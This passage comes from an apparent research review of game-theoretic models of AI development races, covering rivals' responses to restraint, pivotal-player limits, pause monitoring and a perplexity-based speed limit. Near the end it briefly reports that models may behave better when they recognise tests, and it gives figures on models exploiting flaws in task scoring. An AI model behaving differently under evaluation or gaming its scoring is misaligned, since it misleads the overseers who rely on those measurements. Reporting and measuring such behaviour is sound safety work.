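| Safety share rises to 10 percent | 58.9 | 65 | 67.5 | 25 |
| Safety share rises to 25 percent | 75 | 46 | 53.6 | 26 |
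| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | 61.3 | 63 | 66.1 | 26 |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 78.1 | 51 | 59.1 | 34 |
| Safety research twice as productive | 95 | 32 | 44.0 | 29 |

Developers lose between a quarter and a third of the benefit of shared safety methods by racing faster. On these figures, the objection is a reason to expect less from sharing, but it doesn't justify keeping the methods secret. Even so, the chance of catastrophe stays far above the 4 to 6 percent that Gan finds under a common rule on speed.

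The response may be too large when the safety share is 25 percent and when productivity doubles. In both cases, the modeled developers leave no computing power for customers, but real developers need the income.

Other models suggest that better safety methods could slow developers down. In the main case that Choi and colleagues study, more accurate private tests never make a firm more eager to release early, because the firm learns more by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes firms more willing to keep to a safe pace. Waiting can remove the danger in that model, and a perfect test would remove it in Choi and colleagues', but in Gan's model waiting only reduces it. A rival's response to a published method therefore depends partly on whether the method lets developers confirm that an AI model is safe or only makes a disaster somewhat less likely.

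Another possible drawback of sharing methods is that it could encourage racing. Choi and colleagues find that firms are more likely to race when their systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. If every developer relied on the same published method, their risks would be more alike, because a flaw in the method could affect all their models at once. The method might still make each model safer.

Gan's figures describe changes at all three developers, so they don't show what one safety leader would achieve. The results for more productive research are relevant if a leader publishes a method and every rival adopts it. The results for higher safety shares require every rival to spend more on safety. Gan sets those shares instead of letting developers choose them, so the model can't show whether one developer's spending would lead the others to spend more. If only one developer raised its safety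 share to 25 percent and nobody changed speed, Gan's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 68 percent, compared with 46 percent if all three raised their shares to that level.

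## How the number and size of developers change the answer

The view that one developer has no lasting influence holds only when there are many developers, while the other three can hold with just two. The theorems behind that first view don't establish whether a very big firm surrounded by small ones counts as one of many or one of a few. Models of AI races also differ on whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous.

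### How many players can matter at once

*Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1996) examines how many members of a group can each shift the probability of the same outcome by more than a chosen threshold. If every player's choice carries some independent noise, the number of these pivotal players has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the group.

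*A note on the number of α-pivotal players* (Becker, 2012) uses a variance argument to get nearly the same limit. Suppose an industry body votes on a safety standard, and each firm's recorded vote is equally likely to be yes or no.

1. Let βᵢ be the amount by which firm i's vote shifts the probability of adoption. The probability is βᵢ/2 above its average after a yes and βᵢ/2 below it after a no, so this vote accounts for a variance of βᵢ²/4.
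2. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4.
3. Because the votes are independent, the parts of the variance that they account for can't add up to more than the whole. The sum of all the βᵢ² is therefore at most 1.

Fewer than 1/β² firms can each shift the outcome by more than β. For example, if β is 0.1, fewer than 100 firms can each shift it by more than 10 percentage points, whether 200 firms vote or 2 million.

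*The Player's Effect* (Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues, 2008) gives a more general version of the limit. It scales the outcome from −1 to 1 and counts a player as pivotal if, with a probability above p, learning that player's signal moves the expected outcome by more than α. Fewer than 8/(pα²) players can be pivotal. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky had proved such a limit for fully independent signals, but this version requires only pairwise independence, meaning that one player's signal reveals nothing about any other single player's. If all the signals always agreed, each one would reveal the outcome completely and the limit would no longer hold.

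Under majority rule, a vote changes the result only when the other votes are tied. The table shows how far one firm can shift the result, in percentage points. In the last column, the body misrecords one vote in ten, so changing a vote has only 80 percent of its usual effect.

| Firms | Limit on average influence from the variance argument | Influence under majority rule | With one vote in ten misrecorded |
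|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 45 | 38 | 30 |
| 101 | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 10,001 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The variance argument slightly overestimates how many firms can be pivotal. According to Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, majority rule produces the largest possible number of pivotal players, so no other rule would make many more firms pivotal.

The same reasoning applies to the inspector in the Careful/Fast example, who misreads each firm's move with probability q. If every firm intends to be Careful, the number of firms that can each shift the group's response by more than β is less than

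(1 − 2q)² / (4q(1 − q)β²).

At most 177 firms can each shift the response by more than 10 percentage points if there is one mistake in ten, compared with at most four firms if there are four mistakes in ten. The limit grows without bound as mistakes become rarer, which is why a hundred firms could all be pivotal under the grim trigger. For five firms, the formula allows an average influence of up to 60 percentage points each with one mistake in ten, but only 9 points with four in ten. In a group as small as the leading AI developers, each member's influence is therefore negligible only if the group's information is very poor.

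A small influence may also be worth acting on if enough depends on it. A firm will give up a gain G to improve the odds of an outcome worth W to it only if its influence on those odds is greater than G/W. With a mistake rate of one in ten, at most seven firms can have that much influence if W is twice G, but 177 can if W is ten times G. The number of firms that can have a reason to hold back grows with the square of W/G. *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) finds the same relationship in a single-round model where an outside party rewards good conduct. In that model, cooperation is impossible if the square of the largest reward, multiplied by the information available per player, is small.

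### Large firms among small ones

These limits concern averages, and firms of unequal size can have very unequal influence. Suppose votes on the standard are weighted by computing power. Three large firms have ten units each, and 21 small firms have one unit each. If every vote is equally likely to be yes or no, each large firm's vote can shift the probability of a yes result by 49 percentage points, and each small firm's by about 1.

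If the three large firms were the only ones, each would have an influence of 50 points, so the 21 extra competitors make almost no difference to their influence. In a vote among 25 equal firms, each would have an influence of only 16 points. The number of AI companies is therefore a poor guide to whether any one of them is negligible.

A small company with a dangerous model could matter far more than its computing power suggests, depending on how the companies' risks combine.

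### Whose conduct sets the risk

Suppose three developers would each create a risk of catastrophe through their own conduct, with chances of 20, 30 and 10 percent, and the first has the most advanced technology. The table shows the overall chance, in percent, under three assumptions about how these risks combine, and how it changes if one developer becomes perfectly safe while the others don't change their conduct.

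| Change | Only the least safe developer matters | Only the leader matters | Every developer adds a separate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Leader becomes safe | 30 | 0 | 37 |
| Least safe developer becomes safe | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Safest developer becomes safe | 30 | 20 | 44 |

If the danger depends only on the least safe developer, no other developer can reduce it directly. Even the least safe developer can reduce it only to the level set by the next least safe.

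If the danger depends only on the leading developer, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, that developer can remove the danger by stopping, but only until a rival takes the lead.

When separate risks add up, as in Gan's model, every developer has some influence, but that influence shrinks as the industry is divided among a larger number of equal developers. If all developers are equally dangerous and the total chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, making one of them perfectly safe would lower that chance to 60 percent in a group of three and 71 percent in a group of ten. In a group of a hundred, it would hardly change.

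Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyzes a race in which the least restrained developer sets the risk. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, x. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if anyone's x passes an unknown threshold. If no catastrophe happens, developer i wins a prize with probability

xᵢ^α / (the sum of xⱼ^α over all developers),

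where α measures how strongly the contest favors the better technology. A catastrophe costs each developer 1, and the prize is worth π.

The developer with the loosest restrictions on its technology determines the risk of a catastrophe, so any stricter developer can relax its restrictions to that level without adding risk. All developers therefore end up equally strict, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. Whether that level can last depends only on the developer that values the prize most, so a cautious developer does not change the outcome merely by being cautious.

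If the risk rises in proportion to x, the lowest chance of catastrophe that N developers can sustain is

1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)),

unless a lower cap on x applies. With a prize worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe (π = 0.1), the formula gives the following percentages.

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe at α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe at α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 42 |
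| 3 | 6.1 | 39 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 32 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 21 |

In this model, two is the worst number of competitors for safety, provided that the prize for winning is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. With more rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe would harm each developer as much as before. A developer with no rivals would take no avoidable risk.

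The formula also implies that if one of two developers withdraws, the other no longer has a reason to take risks, but if one of three withdraws, the remaining two take slightly more risk. In the three-developer case with α = 3, the withdrawal raises the chance of catastrophe from 6.1 to 6.7 percent.

Maximum recklessness by every developer is also always an equilibrium, because no developer can lower the danger alone once the others have abandoned restraint. Polborn notes that if the developers moved one after another, only the safest equilibrium would remain. A developer that moves first could therefore help, even though it can't reduce the risk alone, because the others would see its choice and no longer need to expect the worst. But it couldn't reduce the group's risk below the level that the most reckless developer will accept.

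### What happens when firms join the race

Polborn, working with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, later used a different model and reached the opposite conclusion about extra competitors. In this model, firms share a fixed pool of industry resources. When more firms share the pool, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, there is also a critical number of firms above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for each of them. A simpler calculation illustrates why. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −1 to every firm, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If N firms are equally likely to win, each expects 0.9/N − 0.1, which is zero with nine firms and −0.01 with ten. Each of the ten still keeps racing, because the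 others could cause a catastrophe without it, so leaving would lower its expected value to about −0.1. In the full model, the danger also grows with the number of firms, which lowers the critical number.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI in the model, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. It also reports that a publicly funded project that put safety ahead of speed could make private firms more cautious, so an additional competitor of this kind can reduce the danger.

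In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually increase the danger. With full enmity and μ = 1, if nobody knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the chances are 67, 75 and 83 percent.

Adding teams can reduce the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. If the teams know one another's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 22 percent, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability.

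Gan reports two versions of the effect of adding developers. In both, every developer has its own computing power, so a newcomer adds to the industry's total instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. The main version holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given speed, so each developer's part of it shrinks as the group grows. The alternative holds each developer's own hazard constant. (Gan's formulas imply the research shares and risks in the last two columns.)

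| Developers | Main version: research share (percent) | Main version: chance of catastrophe (percent) | Constant hazard per developer: research share (percent) | Constant hazard per developer: chance of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 53 | 35 | 56 |
| 3 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| 4 | 95 | 81 | 35–50 | 81–84 |
| 5 | 95 | 81 | 35 | 87 |

The jump from 11 to 95 percent depends heavily on the assumption that a developer becomes less dangerous when others join. If each new company builds another equally dangerous line of models, it is more realistic to assume that a developer stays as dangerous as before. Under that assumption, individual developers race less hard once there are more than three, as in Polborn's model, but the total danger still rises because there are more of them.

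The alternative also explains an apparent conflict in Gan's results. Two developers choose 11 percent in the main version, but when one of three developers nearly stops, the other two slow only to 35 percent. A competitor's withdrawal doesn't make the remaining developers' own models more dangerous, so they have less reason to slow down than the two developers in the main version.

### How a dropout affects groups of different sizes

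This example from Gan's model sets the prize at three times what a developer keeps in any case (Π/B = 3). When one developer nearly stops, its rivals' reward for a month's lead changes as follows.

| Developers at the start | Reward for a month's lead before (percent) | Reward after one drops out (percent) | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 0 | Slow down sharply |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | Slow down |
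| 4 | 2.41 | 2.50 | Speed up slightly |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.41 | Speed up |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.67 | Speed up |
| 100 | 0.216 | 0.218 | Almost none |

In general, Gan's formulas imply that the others slow down only if Π/B is greater than N² − 3N + 1, which is 1 for three developers, 5 for four and 11 for five. The rivals in the table can speed up only if they aren't already putting all the computing power they can into research.

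With a hundred developers, one withdrawal has almost no effect on the others, so the contest supports the view that a single firm among many is negligible. In groups of four to ten, a withdrawal makes rivals speed up. At this prize, it makes them slow down only in groups of two or three. The theorems about large groups don't capture this difference because they cover only later rewards and punishments.

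### The frontier in late 2026

The industry looks more like three large leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) with smaller followers (Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai) than a group of equals.

The response to a dropout changes direction at around three competitors, so it matters whether a follower counts as a fourth. In Gan's contest, a follower one year behind three level leaders has a 12 percent chance of winning the prize, and each leader has a 29 percent chance. If one leader drops out, the reward for a month's lead falls from 2.48 to 2.43 percent for each of the other two. That is a 2 percent drop, compared with 10 percent without a follower, so one developer a year behind removes most of the leaders' incentive to ease off.

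A follower can limit the direct benefit of the leaders' restraint, and how much it does so depends on how risks combine. If risk depends only on the most advanced developer, the leaders can delay it by no more than the follower's lag. Suppose all the leaders slow to half speed while a follower six months behind continues at full speed. The follower catches up after 12 months, when the frontier has made only six months of progress. From then on, the frontier advances at the follower's full speed but stays six months behind where it would have been. If the leaders stopped completely, the delay would still be six months, but the follower would catch up sooner.

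A leader that pauses alone delays the frontier only by the length of its lead, unless its rivals respond. With three companies close together, that lead may be short. If all three paused, the delay would depend on how far behind them Moonshot and the other followers were. Differences in test scores don't translate directly into months. A follower that learns from the leaders' models would also advance more slowly if the leaders stopped releasing new ones.

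If each developer adds a separate risk, a small follower undoes much less of the benefit. In Gan's model, a follower that has a tenth of a leader's computing power and puts half of its computing power into capability research would finish in about 33 months, compared with 18 for the leaders, if it started from the same capability level.

If the three leaders obey the common rule and the follower doesn't, Gan's formulas imply a chance of catastrophe of about 21 percent, compared with 6 percent without the follower and 79 percent if all four race. The follower more than triples the danger that remains under the rule, but the leaders' restraint still prevents most of the danger of a four-way race. The estimate is generous to the follower in one respect, because the model assumes that a developer's safety research is just as productive with fewer chips.

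In both cases, the result depends on which developers an agreement covers. None of the six companies that signed the White House accord is Chinese, so a speed limit among its signatories would not bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Export controls on chips could put those three companies further behind or reduce their computing power.

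## What rivals can see, and how soon

A limit on AI development can change a rival's behavior only if the rival can tell whether other developers are keeping to it. Developers may learn how capable a competitor's models are, how fast the competitor is advancing, or how much it is doing for safety. Better information about speed usually makes mutual restraint easier, but better information about capability can make a race more dangerous. Outsiders can currently learn very little about a developer's safety effort.

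### Knowing how close the race is

Armstrong and colleagues solved their model of racing teams under three assumptions: each team knows no team's capability, only its own, or every team's. The table gives the percent chance of disaster under each assumption when two teams race. As before, e is the enmity between the teams and μ is the importance of capability.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
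|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |

In this model, the race is always safest when developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Real developers know roughly how good their own systems are, so the last two columns are the useful comparison for them. Also learning a rival's capability usually raises the danger, except when enmity and μ are both low.

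When teams know only their own capability, the winner is likely to be reckless only if every team is weak, and with n teams the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner is likely to be reckless if the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let luck matter too. In their model of two teams, a team whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

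1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about a rival has two opposing effects. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less and take more care, while teams that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only in more decisive races, where m is above about 6. Below that, the calming effect is stronger. Even in very decisive races, the difference can be small. If the higher score always wins, their formulas give a 49 percent chance of disaster for these values, whether information is public or private.

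Emery and colleagues expect that small leads are more likely to decide AI races if progress comes mainly from running known methods on more computing power, and less likely to if researchers don't know which methods will work. If small leads do decide the race, detailed capability figures could make the leading companies race harder, because they would probably learn that they are close to each other. A company that learned it was far behind might ease off.

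In both models, teams choose their safety levels simultaneously, so they can't respond to one another's precautions. The results are therefore a reason for caution about publishing capability figures, but they don't imply that letting rivals see a developer slow down is dangerous.

### Learning late that a rival has stopped

In the main model of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh also study the case where the rival finds out after a random delay averaging 1/ω. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates.

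In one of their examples, the technology is already so dangerous that each firm would like to stop if the other did. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent per unit of time, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent. The discount rate is 10 percent. While either firm continues, the hazard rate is 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time. Measured in units of current profit, a firm is worth

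- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never finds out.

Suppose a firm's rival will keep racing until it learns that the firm has stopped. The firm then does better to stop first only if the rival learns this within 15 units of time on average. With a longer average delay, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, but there are also equilibria in which both stop.

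The threshold is this long because racing is such a bad option. With an average delay of 15 units, the news would reach the rival before disaster only about once in 16 times, yet a firm would do as well by stopping as by racing. The general condition for stopping first to pay is

ω > rα/(λ − α + β),

where r is the discount rate, λ is the hazard rate, and α and β are the effects of a firm's own progress and its rival's progress on its profit. If the hazard rate were only slightly above 0.5, the average delay could be at most about 5 units. Firms therefore need faster news when the danger is smaller.

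If news travels faster than the threshold, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. But each would rather stop second, so they may both continue for a while past the point where they would have stopped with instant news. Fudenberg and Koh show that this overshoot is short when detection is fast:

1. The firm that stops second gains only the progress it makes before it hears that the other has stopped. This gain shrinks in proportion to the average delay.
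2. While both continue, each loses expected profit at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast news travels.
3. A firm is therefore willing to hold out only for a time roughly proportional to the delay.

The expected overshoot is at most of order 1/ω. Once detection is fast, halving the average delay roughly halves this limit.

### When a rival might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop even after hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh model this by giving each firm some chance of being a type that never stops. A developer convinced that the danger was negligible would behave like that type.

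Two firms that are willing to stop can do so together on a date both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. The table shows how much trust each approach requires in the same example, where trust is the probability that the rival is willing to stop.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together (percent) | Trust needed to stop first (percent) | Outcome if trust is 8.3 percent |
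|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 | 30 | Both stop together or both race forever |
| 1 | 12 | 11 | Both race forever |
| 0.25 | 29 | 6.3 | Stopping first can pay |

With an average delay of 4, the outcome depends on trust, meaning the probability that a rival is willing to stop. Below 6.9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 6.9 and 30 percent, willing firms all stop immediately in one equilibrium, but in another no firm ever stops. Above 30 percent, a firm would rather stop first than race forever against a rival that is unlikely to stop on its own. Two willing firms can still both race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows. If the odds that the rival is willing are twice the threshold odds, the probability that both race forever is at most 25 percent.

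As detection gets faster, cooperation can collapse and then return. A firm that has agreed to stop on a set date can instead keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for proof is risky because the danger continues in the meantime. Faster news shortens that period, so firms no longer stop without proof, and the agreement collapses. But faster news also makes it less risky to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow. With trust at 8.3 percent, endless racing is the only outcome when the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, but the firms can stop if the delay is shorter or longer.

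These trust levels are low because the example assumes an extreme danger. Two developers planning to pause on the same day should still consider whether each would wait for proof from the other. Better monitoring could make waiting more tempting, unless it were good enough for one of them to go first.

### Models that rivals haven't seen

Competitors can easily see a new release, but not the stronger models that a developer may already be using internally. Fudenberg and Koh add a gap between internal and visible capabilities to their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, citing the *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), a pilot assessment by the evaluation organization METR of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. In the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, L, before they start to earn profits and create risk.

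A firm that secretly speeds up can race for a lag of L years before its rival notices. If a firm developing safely moves at a fraction g of full speed, the racing firm gains a lead of L(1 − g). With g = 0.5 and a one-year lag, the lead is half a year of full-speed development. The rival can then race too, but it can't erase that lead by matching the firm's speed.

How much the lag matters depends on the hazard. The table uses the values from the earlier pacing example, in which a firm's own progress raises its profit by 6 percent a year.

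| Hazard above the safety threshold (percent a year) | Longest lag at which both firms can keep to a safe pace |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | None, even with a very short lag |
| 2.05 | 8 months |
| 2.1 | 1.3 years |
| 2.5 | 8.4 years |
| 3 or more | Any lag |

A lag of a few months therefore prevents cooperation only if the danger is barely large enough to support cooperation even without a lag. But these growth rates may be too low for AI. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the 8.4-year limit would shrink to 10 months.

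The model also leaves out the danger that METR examined, because hidden capabilities in the model create no risk before release. If they were dangerous earlier, cheating would be less attractive, because a firm would face that danger before it earned anything from its secret progress.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. An outside evaluator working inside a company could shorten or even eliminate the lag before rivals learn of its progress. To do this, the evaluator would have to tell rivals how fast the company was advancing, not just whether its models had passed a safety test.

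### How much monitoring a pause needs

Monitoring has to detect a secret advance while there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies how much time there is when two countries pause AI development. The follower starts six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time. If monitoring exposes a breakout in time, the other country resumes development and both end up racing. A secret advance therefore doesn't pay if the chance of catching it in time is at least 32 percent:

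0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5.

If monitoring exposes a breakout at a rate of m per month, and the country has w months to respond, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − exp(−mw). Deterrence then requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs money, and in Gan's example neither country will pay for an m above 0.056.

| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Monitoring rate needed (per month) |
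|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret advance would take less time to succeed with each passing month. The required monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also did the same verified safety research, cooperation could last 25.5 months.

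A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. That would require a monitoring rate of 0.087, which is higher than either country would accept. Leading companies of similar size might have even less time to respond to one another. Gan's payoffs are illustrative values for governments, though, so these timings don't apply directly to companies. The response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In Gan's calibration, a follower that broke a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after resuming.

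At the minimum monitoring rate needed for deterrence, a country that did break out would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

### What outsiders can check about safety

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as an example, the United States and China would declare their computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training would take place only in audited clusters. These checks could reveal a secret training run, but they would be less useful for measuring safety investment because safety and capability research can use the same chips.

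Computing power is also an incomplete measure of progress, because an inspector who only counted chips would miss gains from using them more efficiently. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ computing operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from such efficiency gains.

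Rivals can learn what a developer has promised from its safety framework, and what its own tests found from the system cards it publishes with new models. In recent Anthropic system cards, scores on an automated measure of misalignment fall from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that newer models are also better at recognizing tests, IT之家 reports. Lower scores may therefore partly reflect models behaving better when they know they are being tested.

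Outside testers can check released models without relying on the developer's account. The startup Gray Swan measures how often models exploit flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, did best on a different test, where attackers hide malicious instructions in material the model reads.

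Public rankings like these could give developers a reason to match a safer rival on the hazards that testers measure. The rankings don't show how much a developer spends on safety or how it handles unreleased models. A developer might score well because it did a lot of safety research or because it trained its model for that kind of test.

Restraint inside a company is harder to confirm. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can see when training begins. The post makes the same objection to Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Safety research is exempt from that wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

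The post does accept that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus. A false statement there carries legal risk, which makes the claim more credible than a blog post alone would, but rivals still can't use it to check the dates. OpenAI also said it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, but Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that it was unclear by the end of November whether that pause was still in effect.

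Evaluators with access to internal systems could check such claims. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of this.

### A common yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. This would let developers compare their progress before they release a model. He also proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

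OpenAI reports pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, where lower values mean better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the recent model. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

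A reliable measure of this kind could reduce the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company can calculate it before releasing anything. It would also show rivals how close they are, with the mixed effects Emery and colleagues describe. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

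Pachocki also acknowledged several weaknesses. Developers use different training data and test their models on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Models can become more capable by reasoning at length without getting better at predicting text. Since OpenAI's test text comes from its own private code, outsiders can't verify its results.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and said developers could relax them as safety methods improved. They argued that common standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind, and suggested perplexity as a possible measure. Webtekno notes that they didn't propose a way to enforce the limits.

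Kaplan replied on December 4 and published the pretraining losses of successive Claude models. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that pretraining loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. The table shows Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests on a single scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method.

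| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same problem appears with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical losses even though their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

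Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could avoid the limit with almost no downside by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. That would be a serious flaw in an agreement between rivals, because a developer that kept to the limit couldn't tell whether the others were really holding back.

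Limiting only pretraining could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would track several things: the capabilities of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all of these measures at once, but rivals would have to agree on how to weigh them. Kaplan also supports placing outside auditors inside companies and waiting before using a new frontier model to develop its successor.

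OpenAI's disclosure led a leading rival to publish comparable figures within 12 days. But a firm gives up much less by matching a disclosure than by matching a pause, and Kaplan's reply did not commit Anthropic to OpenAI's proposed limit.

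## How people, models and simulated populations behave in race games

Most of the models described so far assume that each developer chooses its best response to the others. Real decision makers may ignore a rival's restraint when it should change their plans, or copy a rival when doing so doesn't benefit them. Researchers have looked for such behavior in simulated populations, in people playing a simple race game for money, and in language models playing the same game.

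### Populations that imitate success

The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two teams race to finish a fixed number of development steps. In each round, a team can play Safe, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps (s > 1). The teams split a benefit b each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A team that always plays Unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

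The teams in this model belong to a population of 100 and tend to imitate those who earn more, rather than reasoning about each other. Some always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and conditional players start with Safe and then copy their rival's last move.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Relative to one another, the payoffs per unit of time are then:

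- B/2 for each of two Safe teams
- (1 − p)sB for an Unsafe team against a Safe one, which gets nothing
- (1 − p)sB/2 for each of two Unsafe teams.

If Safe and Unsafe teams are equally common, Safe earns more when B/2 is greater than (1 − p) × 3sB/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, safety spreads only when the risk of a setback exceeds 78 percent, even though the teams would earn more if they all played Safe once the risk passed 33 percent. The 78 percent threshold rises to 88 percent with three teams and 94 percent with five, because a larger group is more likely to include an Unsafe team that beats the rest.

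Copying a rival's last move doesn't help a team in a short race. The team is already behind when it responds, and from then on both teams move at the same speed, so it never catches up.

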